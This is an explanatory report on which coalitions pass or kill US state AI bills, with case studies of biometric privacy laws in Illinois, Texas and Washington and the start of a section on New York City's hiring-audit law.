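# Which coalitions have passed or killed US state AI bills, and why

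## The groups that fight over state AI bills, and the points where a bill can die

Most US law aimed specifically at artificial intelligence comes from the states. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes, but no general AI statute. State legislatures, and occasionally city councils, have passed laws on face and fingerprint data, hiring software, algorithmic discrimination, chatbots, and the most capable AI models.

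Most state AI bills fail. The closest thing to an official count comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the association that serves the fifty legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), published that October, reported 1,033 AI bills on NCSL's list for 2025. LexisNexis' *Top Issues for State Lawmakers in 2026* (2025) reported that by December NCSL had found AI bills in all fifty states and new AI laws in 40. An NCSL policy associate gave an Arizona House committee higher figures for the same year, over 1,200 bills and new laws in roughly 45 states, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*. Late signatures may explain some of the gap, and different definitions of an AI bill may explain the rest.

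Other people keep their own lists of state AI legislation. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses NCSL's early data. The lobbying firm MultiState publishes a running total in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) quotes MultiState's final figures for 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. Brennen (2026) counted laws for a technology-policy centre at New York University in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Engine, a lobby for start-ups, also gives a figure for 2026 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

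| Period | Who counted | Bills introduced | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Parinandi and colleagues, from NCSL's list | 181 | 27 |
| 2023 | MultiState | under 200 | |
| 2024 | MultiState | over 600 | nearly 100 |
| 2025 | MultiState, quoted by the Institute for Family Studies | 1,136 | 136 |
| 2025, bills affecting industry | Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 (passed or signed) |
| 2025 | Brennen | | 159 |
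| 2026, to 1 July | Brennen | | 109 |
| 2026 | Engine | more than 1,500 | |

These counts vary widely by source. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number of 2025 laws at roughly 100, compared with Brennen's 159. NCSL found 589 bills aimed at the private sector that year, up from 86 in 2023, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). That is nearly three times the Future of Privacy Forum's 210.

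Both sides of the debate over preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, also cite these counts. David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills to argue for preemption. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes it, replied that 136 of the bills had become law, of which 26 directly regulated AI companies.

According to MultiState, about 12 percent of AI bills became law in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the share at just under 10 percent for industry-facing AI bills, a gap small enough that definitions could easily explain it. These rates don't show that industry kills the bills it dislikes, since most bills on most subjects fail. Seeing what industry does requires looking at which groups took part in the fight over a bill and where the bill stopped.

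### Who takes sides

A coalition is the set of groups that took the same side on a bill, whether or not they worked together. The usual supporters of AI bills have little in common. Civil-liberties groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, want limits on surveillance. Civil-rights groups want protection from software that sorts people by race, sex or disability. Both bring lawyers, draft language and credibility with Democratic legislators, but little money. Civil-liberties groups may also oppose a bill on free-speech grounds, particularly if it restricts political deepfakes.

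Consumer groups want people to know when software has judged them and to be able to appeal. They have the public's trust and some research of their own. Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) found 20 bills on automated decisions that year, two of which became law. Unions want a human to make decisions about hiring, discipline and firing. They have members in every district, campaign money and, at least in states like California, legislators who owe them something. AI safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety, worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and want the companies that build it to test their models and report accidents. They have the support of eminent scientists and a few wealthy donors, but hardly any voters.

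Two more groups join the supporters on particular bills. Family-policy and child-safety organisations, such as the Institute for Family Studies, can attract Republican support. Trial lawyers, who represent injured people for a share of the winnings, contribute campaign money and courtroom experience. They usually want a single clause, the one that lets their clients sue.

The large AI developers have knowledge of how the systems work that no other group has, and legislators depend on them for it even while trying to regulate them. They also have lobbyists in every large state capital and can hint at withholding a product from a state. They do not always act together, and a company can change its position. In 2026, OpenAI dropped its opposition to Illinois's bill on advanced models and endorsed it, according to MultiState's newsletter *Weekly Updates*.

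Start-ups and their investors argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Engine objects more to inconsistency between states than to any single rule, because a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state regulation, had raised over $100 million by September 2026, according to MultiState.

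Trade associations and chambers of commerce oppose bills on behalf of companies that prefer not to do so publicly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a typical example. CCIA (2026) acknowledges that state lawmakers have legitimate concerns, but objects to broad definitions, complex compliance duties and liability for what users do with a product. It asks for one national approach instead.

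The last group is deployers. In AI law, a developer builds a system and a deployer uses it on people, as when a bank scores loans. Hospitals, insurers and school districts can also be deployers. Deployers often know their local legislators far better than any technology company does. They usually argue that other laws already regulate them and ask for an exemption. Granting one may stop a powerful opponent from fighting the bill, but the bill then covers fewer people.

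### From committee to courtroom

A veto point is any stage at which opponents can stop or weaken a bill. Opponents need to win at only one stage, because supporters have to get the bill through all of them.

A new bill goes first to a committee for its subject, such as labour or the judiciary. The chair usually decides whether it gets a hearing. Members can hold the bill, pass it, or pass it on condition that the author accepts amendments. Much of the bargaining over wording happens here, because the author needs a handful of votes and lobbyists know which members could provide them. Most states run sessions over two years, but Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold one regular session in that time, so a bill that misses its deadline there waits for the next legislature.

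A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the committee that controls spending. This includes nearly every bill that an agency would have to enforce. In California, the appropriations committees put costly bills on a "suspense file" and decide hundreds of them in a single hearing, without testimony and usually without giving reasons. Opponents who lost in the first committee get another chance to stop the bill, without having to argue against it in public.

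The next step is the floor vote in each chamber, which gets the most press coverage but probably matters least. Parinandi and colleagues estimated that, when a bill to protect consumers from AI reached a final vote, a Democratic legislator had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes and a Republican had an 84 percent chance. Leaders rarely schedule a vote they expect to lose. By MultiState's count, California's legislature considered 96 AI bills in 2026 and passed fewer than half through both chambers. Most of the rest presumably never came to a final vote.

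A governor can veto the bill, as California's Gavin Newsom did with SB 1047 in 2024, or get it changed beforehand by threatening a veto. New York governors have unusual room to bargain. Bills that pass in June may wait until December for a decision, and governors use that time to seek amendments in exchange for a signature. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes governors vetoing or otherwise derailing the broad AI bills of earlier years because they thought them too hard on the industry. A legislator answers to one district and may never hear from the companies that a statewide official hears from weekly.

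After a bill is signed, opponents can still push to repeal, delay or rewrite it before it takes effect, and legislators often set that date a year or more away so that companies can prepare. A law is easier to undo before it starts, because nobody has benefited from it yet and companies that haven't spent money on compliance have a strong reason to keep lobbying. In 2024, Consumer Reports gave February 2026 as the start date of Colorado's AI Act. The law did not take effect then, and legislators replaced it in May 2026 before it had applied to anyone. Illinois's audits of large AI developers are not due to begin until January 2028.

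Many laws also leave the detail to an agency or the attorney general, who writes rules after taking comments. Few people besides lawyers and lobbyists read these rules, but they can determine whether a phrase like "meaningful human review" costs a company a great deal or almost nothing. Colorado's attorney general issued draft rules of this kind in August 2026.

Finally, opponents can sue to block a law after it passes. Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The federal government can also sue, and President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to do so in December 2025. MultiState reported that the task force had filed no cases by September 2026.

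### The clauses that get traded

Two bills with the same stated purpose can differ greatly in strength, usually because of a few clauses that newspapers rarely mention.

One dispute is over who is liable. In 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the most common approach in general AI bills was to regulate systems used in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, school admission, insurance and health care. These bills cover automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes such decisions, and have to divide duties between the developer that builds the system and the deployer that uses it. Developers argue that they don't control what customers do with a general tool, while deployers argue that they can't see inside software they bought.

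A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot, in a case that MultiState calls a touchstone for American lawmakers. The chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The ruling settled the easier question, whether a company is liable for the chatbot it uses. Legislators still fight over whether the company that built a faulty system should pay as well.

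Bills can also die over who may sue. If only the attorney general can enforce a law, enforcement depends on that office's budget and interest. A private right of action lets injured people go to court themselves, and some bills add a fixed sum for each violation. At $1,000 per violation, a company whose software unlawfully screened 100,000 applicants could face a $100 million class action without anyone having to prove a single applicant's losses. Supporters say this threat is why companies would obey. Business groups say it invites suits over technicalities, and many will accept nearly any duty in a bill before they accept this clause. States can use both methods. Minnesota's 2026 ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs carries civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation and lets victims sue.

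A right to cure gives a company a period, commonly 30 or 60 days after notice, to fix a violation and avoid the penalty. This is sensible for a small firm that misread a complicated statute. But it can mean that a large firm faces no penalty for its first violation, and since regulators catch only some violations, the firm's best policy may be to wait for a notice before complying. The right to cure also does nothing for an applicant the software has already rejected. One compromise is to end the right to cure a few years after the law takes effect.

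Bills also differ over impact assessments, which are written studies of the harms a system may cause, done before or during its use. The burden on a company depends on who does the study and who reads it. A company that assesses itself and keeps the result private has only some paperwork to do. The burden is heavier if it must send the study to the attorney general, publish it, or let an outside auditor check it. Developers also object, correctly, that detailed assessments expose trade secrets and give evidence to anyone who later sues them, which is part of the reason the other side wants them.

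Sponsors can concede any of these clauses and still keep the bill's title and list of duties, so a coalition can pass a bill without getting most of what it wanted. Counting the laws passed won't reveal these concessions.

### Finding out who was on which side

Lobbying disclosures, legislative records and public letters help show who supported or opposed a bill. States require lobbyists to register, and some make them declare a position on each bill. In Colorado, a lobbyist states whether a client supports the bill, opposes it, wants it amended or is only monitoring it. California's lobbying reports name the bills a client worked on and the total spent, but not the client's position or the amount spent on each bill. However, California's committee staff list supporters and opponents in their bill analyses. Texas records which witnesses appeared for and against a bill, and in Illinois anyone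 can file a slip taking a position. Of the three kinds of document, only public letters regularly give reasons.

All of these records are incomplete. A company can stay off the list and let its trade association object. An organisation listed as "monitoring" a bill may be doing only that, or its lobbyist may be talking to the chair every day. A list gives a single line to a union with two million members and a single line to a two-person group with a website. Positions also apply to one version of a bill, so an organisation that dropped its opposition after an amendment can still appear as an opponent in an old analysis. OpenAI, for example, switched sides on the Illinois bill between early 2026 and the end of May. No lobbying register links election spending to a particular bill, and private conversations with a governor's staff usually go unrecorded. The documents are good evidence of who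 took a public position, but much weaker evidence of who influenced the result.

### What research leads one to expect

Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years (*Lobbying and Policy Change*, 2009). Policy did not change on about 60 percent of them. Differences in resources between the sides explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich companies and poor charities often want the same thing and join the same coalition. The other is that existing law already favors the wealthy because of earlier fights, so they mostly need to keep things as they are.

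That last point fits AI well. Businesses that want no new duties can defend the status quo, and delaying a bill helps them almost as much as defeating it. When the same businesses want a change in the law, they face the same obstacle, as when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The study covered Congress, though, and state legislatures move faster and have smaller staffs. It also started from issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it doesn't measure how much money helps keep a subject off the agenda.

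In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper made a different argument, based on the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers generally got the rules they wanted so long as voters weren't paying attention, because politicians and reporters deferred to their expertise. Managers had much less control over executive pay, which made voters angry. For AI bills, this suggests that business should do best in spending committees and rulemaking, and worst when a frightening story is on the front page. The evidence comes from only a handful of countries, and an issue may attract public attention partly because business has already begun to lose.

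State AI laws from 2026 fit Culpepper's prediction fairly well. Brennen counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, after reports linked such products to suicides. Over the same months, he saw a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, a subject that is important but hard to put in a headline. Brennen himself raises a rival explanation. Trump's December 2025 order told federal officials to leave child-safety laws alone, so legislators who chose that subject had less to fear from Washington. Both explanations could well be true, and the counts can't distinguish between them.

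The closest study of AI bills is by Parinandi and colleagues. They sorted the 181 bills of 2018 to 2022 into those that protected consumers and those that did something else, such as promote the industry, and collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final roll calls. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for the consumer-protection bills. The study found no clear party pattern on the others. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high, and somewhat more likely when Democrats held the whole government, though the result for Democratic control is statistically weak.

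This evidence is limited. A law normally has to pass two chambers, so the 27 enacted bills alone should have produced around fifty floor votes, and 32 roll calls can't be the full set. The inflation figure is national and takes one value a year, so with about half a dozen years of data, its apparent effect could reflect nearly anything else that changed. The paper also reports that AI votes grew more partisan over time, but its printed formula for measuring this, taken literally, gives a perfect party-line vote a score of zero, the same as a unanimous one. This is probably a typesetting error. More seriously for a study of coalitions, the models include no interest groups, and the data stop in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

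Newer figures make party look less important to whether a state acts. According to Brennen, 61 percent of states with a Republican governor and Republican control of both chambers had enacted an AI law in 2026 by July, compared with 69 percent of states under full Democratic control. Of the new laws, 31 percent had sponsors from both parties, but only 7 percent had primary sponsors from both. The parties differ more in what they propose. Republican chatbot bills included strong age checks and parental oversight more often than Democratic ones. California, New York and Illinois are the only states that have passed a general safety law for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and each had a Democratic legislature and governor at the time.

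## Biometric privacy laws in Illinois, Texas and Washington, 2008 to 2026

Biometric data are measurements of the body that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint or a map of a face. States began to regulate them when few legislators had reason to think about AI, but the same laws now govern face recognition, one of the most widely used AI technologies. The best known of these laws is the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois passed in 2008. Business lobbies use it as their standard example of what happens when a legislature lets people sue.

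### A bill without opponents

In the mid-2000s a San Francisco company called Pay By Touch let shoppers pay for groceries by pressing a finger on a scanner linked to their bank accounts. Illinois was one of its test markets. When the company went bankrupt, a court could sell its customer database to pay creditors. Representative Kathleen Ryg, who carried BIPA in the House, told colleagues on May 30, 2008 that Pay By Touch had shut down its service in March, leaving thousands of customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains wondering where their data would go. She said a California bankruptcy court had approved the sale of the database (Illinois House of Representatives, *Transcription Debate*, 2008).

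The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois led the effort to pass the bill, according to its *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025). Senator Terry Link, a Democrat, filed it in February 2008, and Christine Radogno, a Republican, signed on as a chief co-sponsor the next day. The Senate passed it 58–0 in April, and the House passed an amended version 113–0 in May. The Senate accepted the changes 42–0 in July, and Governor Rod Blagojevich signed the bill in October. The vote counts come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008).

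The amendments probably explain much of the lack of opposition. Link's first draft covered public agencies as well as companies. Senators added exceptions for police, prisons and licensing offices. The House then removed government from the bill and set up a committee to study the subject instead. It also exempted banks covered by federal financial-privacy law and, on the day of the vote, contractors working for state or local government. The official history gives no reasons for these changes, but each one removed a group that could have fought the bill.

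Ryg, a sponsor of the bill, told the House, "I know of no opposition to the legislation," and nobody asked a question. A sponsor's word is weak evidence, but three votes with no one opposed support it. Capitol News Illinois' *Court rulings supercharge Illinois' strongest-in-nation biometric privacy law* (2023) also reported that neither chamber debated the bill on the floor.

In 2008, most of the companies that BIPA would later hurt had no reason to pay attention to it. Facebook didn't start suggesting names for faces in photographs until late 2010, and fingerprint time clocks, which later led to hundreds of lawsuits, were not yet common. Under Culpepper's argument about quiet politics, business should win on a subject this obscure, but only if managers are paying attention when voters aren't.

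### What the Act requires

BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs (Illinois General Assembly, *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, 2017), so companies and plaintiffs later argued over whether it covers face maps that software makes from photographs.

A company that holds biometric data must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. It must destroy the data once they have served their purpose, or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. Before collecting anything, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent. It may not sell the data, and it needs consent for most disclosures.

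Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. Under the damages section, reproduced on FindLaw, a winning plaintiff can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if greater. The company may also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

Fixed damages work well in class actions against employers. A lawyer would be unlikely to take a case for one worker's $1,000, but an employer that failed to get consent from one worker usually failed to get it from all of them, and the payroll identifies the members of the class. Compliance is also easy to check because it mostly depends on whether the company has signed forms.

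### From Six Flags to White Castle

Almost nobody sued under BIPA for most of its first decade. In 2015 the Chicago lawyer Jay Edelson sued Facebook over its photo-tagging feature, and around 2017 other law firms began suing employers over time clocks. In many of these cases, courts had to decide whether a person could sue without having suffered any harm beyond the missing consent.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that people can sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing any injury beyond a violation of their rights under the Act. Six Flags, an amusement park company, had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass, and his mother sued. An appellate court had ruled that she needed to show an injury. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that breaking one of the Act's rules violates a person's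 rights and so makes that person "aggrieved", the Act's term for someone entitled to sue.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New Research Shows IL Privacy Lawsuits on the Rise* counted nearly 300 lawsuits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2019, almost four times the 2018 total, and more than 900 in total by September 2021. The Chamber opposes BIPA, but its count came from court filings and fits later estimates. Capitol News Illinois put the total at more than 2,000 by early 2023.

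Facebook settled in 2020 for $650 million, and Illinois users who filed claims received checks of $397. Google later settled a similar case over Google Photos for $100 million. In October 2022 a jury in the first BIPA trial ordered the railroad BNSF to pay $228 million for scanning truck drivers' fingerprints. The judge later threw out that award because damages under BIPA are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

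The ACLU also used BIPA to sue Clearview AI, which had built a face-search engine for police from billions of online photographs. Clearview settled in 2022, agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. In a separate class action, a federal judge in 2025 approved a settlement giving class members a 23 percent stake in Clearview, which didn't have the cash for a conventional payout.

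Two Illinois Supreme Court rulings in February 2023 again increased companies' potential liability. The court first gave people five years to sue, rather than the one year business groups had argued for. Two weeks later it ruled on a suit by Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, which required employees to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs. White Castle argued that her claim dated from the first scan after BIPA took effect in 2008, so she had sued too late. The court ruled 4–3 that a new claim arises with every scan, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023).

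That rule allowed Cothron's case to proceed, but it also meant that a company might owe damages for every scan. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year, without having signed a consent form, would be scanned 500 times.

| Damages for one year | Negligent | Reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|
| One employee, counted per scan | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| One employee, counted per person | $1,000 | $5,000 |
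| 100 employees, counted per scan | $50 million | $250 million |
| 100 employees, counted per person | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Plaintiffs had five years to sue, so the per-scan figures could be five times as large. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million each. In another case, one plaintiff's claim came to $7.5 million, according to *BIPA Cases*, an analysis by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis.

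The Cothron majority wrote that damages were discretionary, so no court had to award such sums, and that nothing in the Act suggested that legislators wanted to destroy a business. But the majority declined to rewrite the statute and suggested that the legislature review the question, as the Federalist Society's *Biometric Privacy Ruling at Illinois Supreme Court Could Cost White Castle Billions* recounts. The three dissenting justices would have limited each worker to one claim, for the first scan.

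Companies did win some cases that year. The same court held that federal labor law blocks BIPA suits by workers with union contracts, who must use their contracts' grievance procedures instead. It also held that BIPA's health-care exemption can cover fingerprints that hospital workers use to unlock medicine cabinets.

### Eight years of failed amendments

Link himself tried to weaken the Act in 2016 with a bill filed just before the Memorial Day weekend. It would have removed scans of faces, irises, retinas and hands from the Act's coverage, leaving only fingerprints and voiceprints, and undercut the pending case against Facebook. The next day, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the ACLU of Illinois, the Consumer Federation of America and others sent a letter opposing it, and the bill failed. The sponsors' main advantage was speed, which they lost once the letter made a seemingly technical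 change look like a favor to Facebook.

Similar Democratic bills in 2018 didn't get far, and neither did Republican ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2252* (2023), proposed by Republican Representative Dan Ugaste, would have tied the extra damages to actual harm and exempted many employers with union contracts. Republicans held too few seats to pass anything alone. Representative Ann Williams, the Democrat who led on privacy in the House, said after the White Castle ruling that a quick change would be premature. She also rejected a right to cure and argued that large technology firms would treat small penalties as a cost of doing business.

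On the other side, Mark Denzler of the Illinois Manufacturers' Association said an unnamed car company had dropped plans to test self-driving vehicles in the state. NetChoice, a technology trade group whose members include Facebook, told The Record that Illinois residents couldn't buy some products, such as certain doorbell cameras. Companies have switched off face features in Illinois, but someone who doesn't want a neighbor's doorbell to recognize her face would count that as a success.

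In 2023, business groups attacked and rejected a partial deal from Senate Democrats, whose leader, Don Harmon, considered it a friendly compromise. Harmon said the groups had "punched us in the nose", according to Capitol Fax's *The bitter and puzzling BIPA fight* (2023). The groups may have thought the White Castle ruling would force Democrats to offer more.

Under the narrow bill that passed in 2024, repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, with at most one recovery. It also allows an electronic signature as written consent. The Senate approved the bill 46–13 and the House 81–30, with nine Republicans in favor, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2024). Williams, who had urged patience a year earlier, sponsored it in the House. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on August 2, according to Benesch's *Illinois Amends Biometric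 Information Privacy Act to Reign in Liquidated Damages* (2024).

The bill cut employers' liability by a factor of hundreds, which was the change worth the most money to business. Privacy groups kept nearly everything else. People can still sue without showing harm, and companies still have no right to fix a violation before being sued. House Republicans probably cast most of the 30 no votes, and some may have thought the bill gave business too little.

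### Disputes after the amendment

The amendment's sponsors left open whether it applied to lawsuits already under way. A lot of money depended on this, because many of the biggest claims predated August 2024. Several federal trial judges ruled that the amendment didn't apply to those cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief in the appeal, and on April 1, 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed with them in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did.

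A unanimous Seventh Circuit panel reasoned that the 2024 amendment to BIPA changed the remedy but not companies' duties, and that Illinois courts apply changes in remedies to pending cases. DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) notes that legislators had put the new text in the damages section, which supported that reading. Illinois courts are free to read the statute differently, since a federal court can only predict how they would rule. The ruling may also send cases back to state court. Federal courts generally hear class actions under state law only when more than $5 million is at stake, and at $5,000 a person, a class would need more than 1,000 people to pass that threshold.

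Smaller damages give companies more reason to fight over who and what the Act covers. Apple lost most of one such fight on September 30, 2026. Its Photos app groups pictures by face, and Apple conceded that it had neither obtained written consent in Illinois nor published a policy for the feature. It argued that it couldn't possess data that it had encrypted and couldn't read. The judge held that Apple controls the data on its servers because it can lock, move or delete them, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). A jury may still have to decide whether Apple's face maps count as scans of face geometry and whether Apple controls the copies on people's phones.

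Samsung won a similar dispute the same year. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by phone and tablet users because they hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. If other judges follow this reasoning, a manufacturer may be able to avoid BIPA by keeping face maps on the device, which would arguably give people much of the protection the law's sponsors wanted.

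Companies have also used the exemptions in Illinois's 2008 law as defenses in court. Union Pacific invoked the exemption for government contractors against truck drivers who say it scanned their fingerprints without consent, but the judge let the case proceed (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*). A seller of glasses invoked the health-care exemption in a suit over a tool that lets customers try on frames by webcam. An appeals court revived the suit in 2026 because a lower court had dismissed it without enough evidence, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

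### Texas leaves it to the attorney general

Texas has had its biometric law in its present form since 2009. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be written. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times the largest fixed damages in Illinois. Only the attorney general can sue.

No Texas attorney general sued under the state's biometric privacy law for more than a decade. Ken Paxton, a Republican, brought the first case in February 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, over Facebook's photo-tagging feature. By then the law firm Edelson's class action in Illinois had produced a $650 million settlement over the same feature, and Facebook had announced it was shutting the feature down. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. Google agreed in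 May 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion, but that settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it is unclear how much was for biometric data.

Texas got more than twice as much from Meta as the Illinois class did, which suggests that private lawsuits aren't the only way to hurt a large company. But Texas didn't enforce its law for thirteen years, and Paxton sued only after private lawyers in Illinois had shown that such a case could succeed. The Texas money also went to the state, while Illinois users got checks. Paxton's two big settlements were with two of the richest companies in the world. Illinois plaintiffs have also sued restaurants, railroads and trucking firms, which an attorney general with limited staff would probably leave alone. Supporters of private lawsuits see this wider enforcement as an advantage, and employers see it as the main problem.

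Texas legislators amended the state's biometric privacy law in 2025 through a broader AI act that took effect in January 2026. A company now can't treat a photograph online as consent unless the person in it made it public. But the law no longer covers biometric data used to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the resulting system to identify a specific person.

### Washington argues over who can sue

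Washington passed its own law in 2017. Companies must give notice and get consent, or offer a way to opt out, before adding a person's biometric identifier to a database for commercial use. Legislators excluded data generated from photographs, video and audio recordings, so the law doesn't cover the photo tagging at issue in the Facebook case. They also exempted security uses and let only the attorney general enforce the law.

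In 2020, Washington passed a law on government use of face recognition. It requires state and local agencies to publish a report before using the technology, have a trained person review decisions with serious consequences, and generally get a warrant before tracking someone. Vendors must let outsiders test their software for accuracy and bias. The sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft, and the company's president, Brad Smith, praised the law as a breakthrough. The ACLU of Washington opposed it because it wanted a moratorium and feared that detailed rules would make face recognition look acceptable before communities had decided whether they wanted it.

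Microsoft sold face-recognition software at the time, so it had an interest in rules it could meet and a stronger interest in avoiding a ban. Washington's rules were still stricter than those of nearly any other state. In 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, went further and banned most government use of the technology.

The same groups fought over the Washington Privacy Act, a general consumer data bill that Senator Reuven Carlyle, a Democrat, first introduced in 2019. It would have let people see, correct and delete the data companies held about them. Microsoft supported it. The Senate passed it 46–1 in 2019, but the House did not pass it.

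In 2020 the Senate passed a new version, again 46–1. The House passed it 56–41, but only after adding a right for consumers to sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Negotiators couldn't agree on that clause before the session ended. In 2021 the Senate voted 48–1 for a third version. House members proposed a compromise that would have let people sue to stop a violation but not for money, but the bill never reached the House floor. Another attempt failed in 2022.

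The Washington Senate passed a privacy bill three times, with nearly every senator of both parties in favor. The bill died because the business coalition preferred no law to one that allowed private lawsuits, while the ACLU and its allies preferred no law to one that only the attorney general could enforce. Businesses could accept the status quo, and privacy groups feared that a weak law would use up legislators' interest in the subject and become the model for other states. Virginia nevertheless adopted much of the text in 2021, with enforcement by the attorney general alone, and other states followed.

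Washington passed a private right to sue in 2023, in the My Health My Data Act. Its sponsors wrote it after the U.S. Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, when many people feared that prosecutors in other states could use data from period-tracking apps and location services. Democrats passed it almost entirely with their own votes, 57–39 in the House and 27–21 in the Senate. The act counts biometric data as health data, so it let people in Washington sue over face scans, a right legislators had withheld in 2017.

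The right to sue is weaker than the one in Illinois because a plaintiff must prove an injury to business or property, and there is no fixed sum per violation. The law also doesn't cover people acting as employees, so it doesn't allow suits like the Illinois time-clock cases.

| Law | Who can sue | Money at stake | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008, amended 2024 | Anyone whose rights a company violates | $1,000 or $5,000 per person, or actual losses if greater | Government and its contractors, banks |
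| Texas, 2009 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Most AI training, since 2026 |
| Washington, 2017 | Attorney general | Civil penalties under consumer law | Data from photos, video and audio; security uses |
| Washington, 2023 | Attorney general and injured people | Proven losses, which a court may triple up to a limit | Employees |

### Why few states have copied Illinois

Legislators in New York, Maryland, Massachusetts and other states have introduced bills modeled on BIPA, usually with the same damages, and most have failed. This is partly because Illinois passed its law before companies were watching for such bills. After Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA lawsuit, companies with lobbyists were unlikely to overlook similar bills. The White Castle estimate also gave opponents a figure they can still easily cite in testimony, even though Illinois has since changed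 the rule behind it.

The time-clock cases also enlarged the opposition. A close copy of BIPA affects any restaurant, nursing home or warehouse with a fingerprint clock, and those employers have owners and managers in every legislative district, whereas a bill limited to social media companies would face opposition from a few large out-of-state firms. The employers may have little interest in face recognition policy, but they want to avoid paying $1,000 per worker over a missing form.

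Supporters can also propose a bill without a private right of action, which is easier to pass. The sponsors of Colorado's 2024 AI Act did this, leaving enforcement to the attorney general. By 2025 about twenty states had general consumer-privacy laws, and none gave people a broad right to sue. California's comes closest, but it lets people sue only over data breaches. A 2019 bill to widen that right died on the state Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, even though California's attorney general supported it.

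In Florida, the House voted 118–1 in 2021 for a privacy bill that allowed private lawsuits. The Senate removed that provision, and the two chambers never agreed. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill that allowed private lawsuits against large data holders and data brokers. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it, warning that the provision would make the state hostile to businesses and nonprofits. The House voted 128–17 to override the veto, but the Senate voted 14–15, short of the required two-thirds.

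## New York City's hiring-audit law, 2020 to 2026

While other legislatures were rejecting copies of the Illinois law, New York City regulated software that screens job applicants. Its Local Law 144 took a different approach, relying more on testing and publicity than on lawsuits. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted the results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) notes that the law was the first of its kind in the country.

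### Support from a vendor, objections from civil-rights groups

Laurie Cumbo, a Brooklyn Democrat and the City Council's majority leader, introduced the bill in February 2020. Her first version was aimed at vendors, who would have had to provide bias audits of their products before selling them (Maurer, 2020, *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*). Employers would also have had to tell candidates that they had used a tool and what it screened for.

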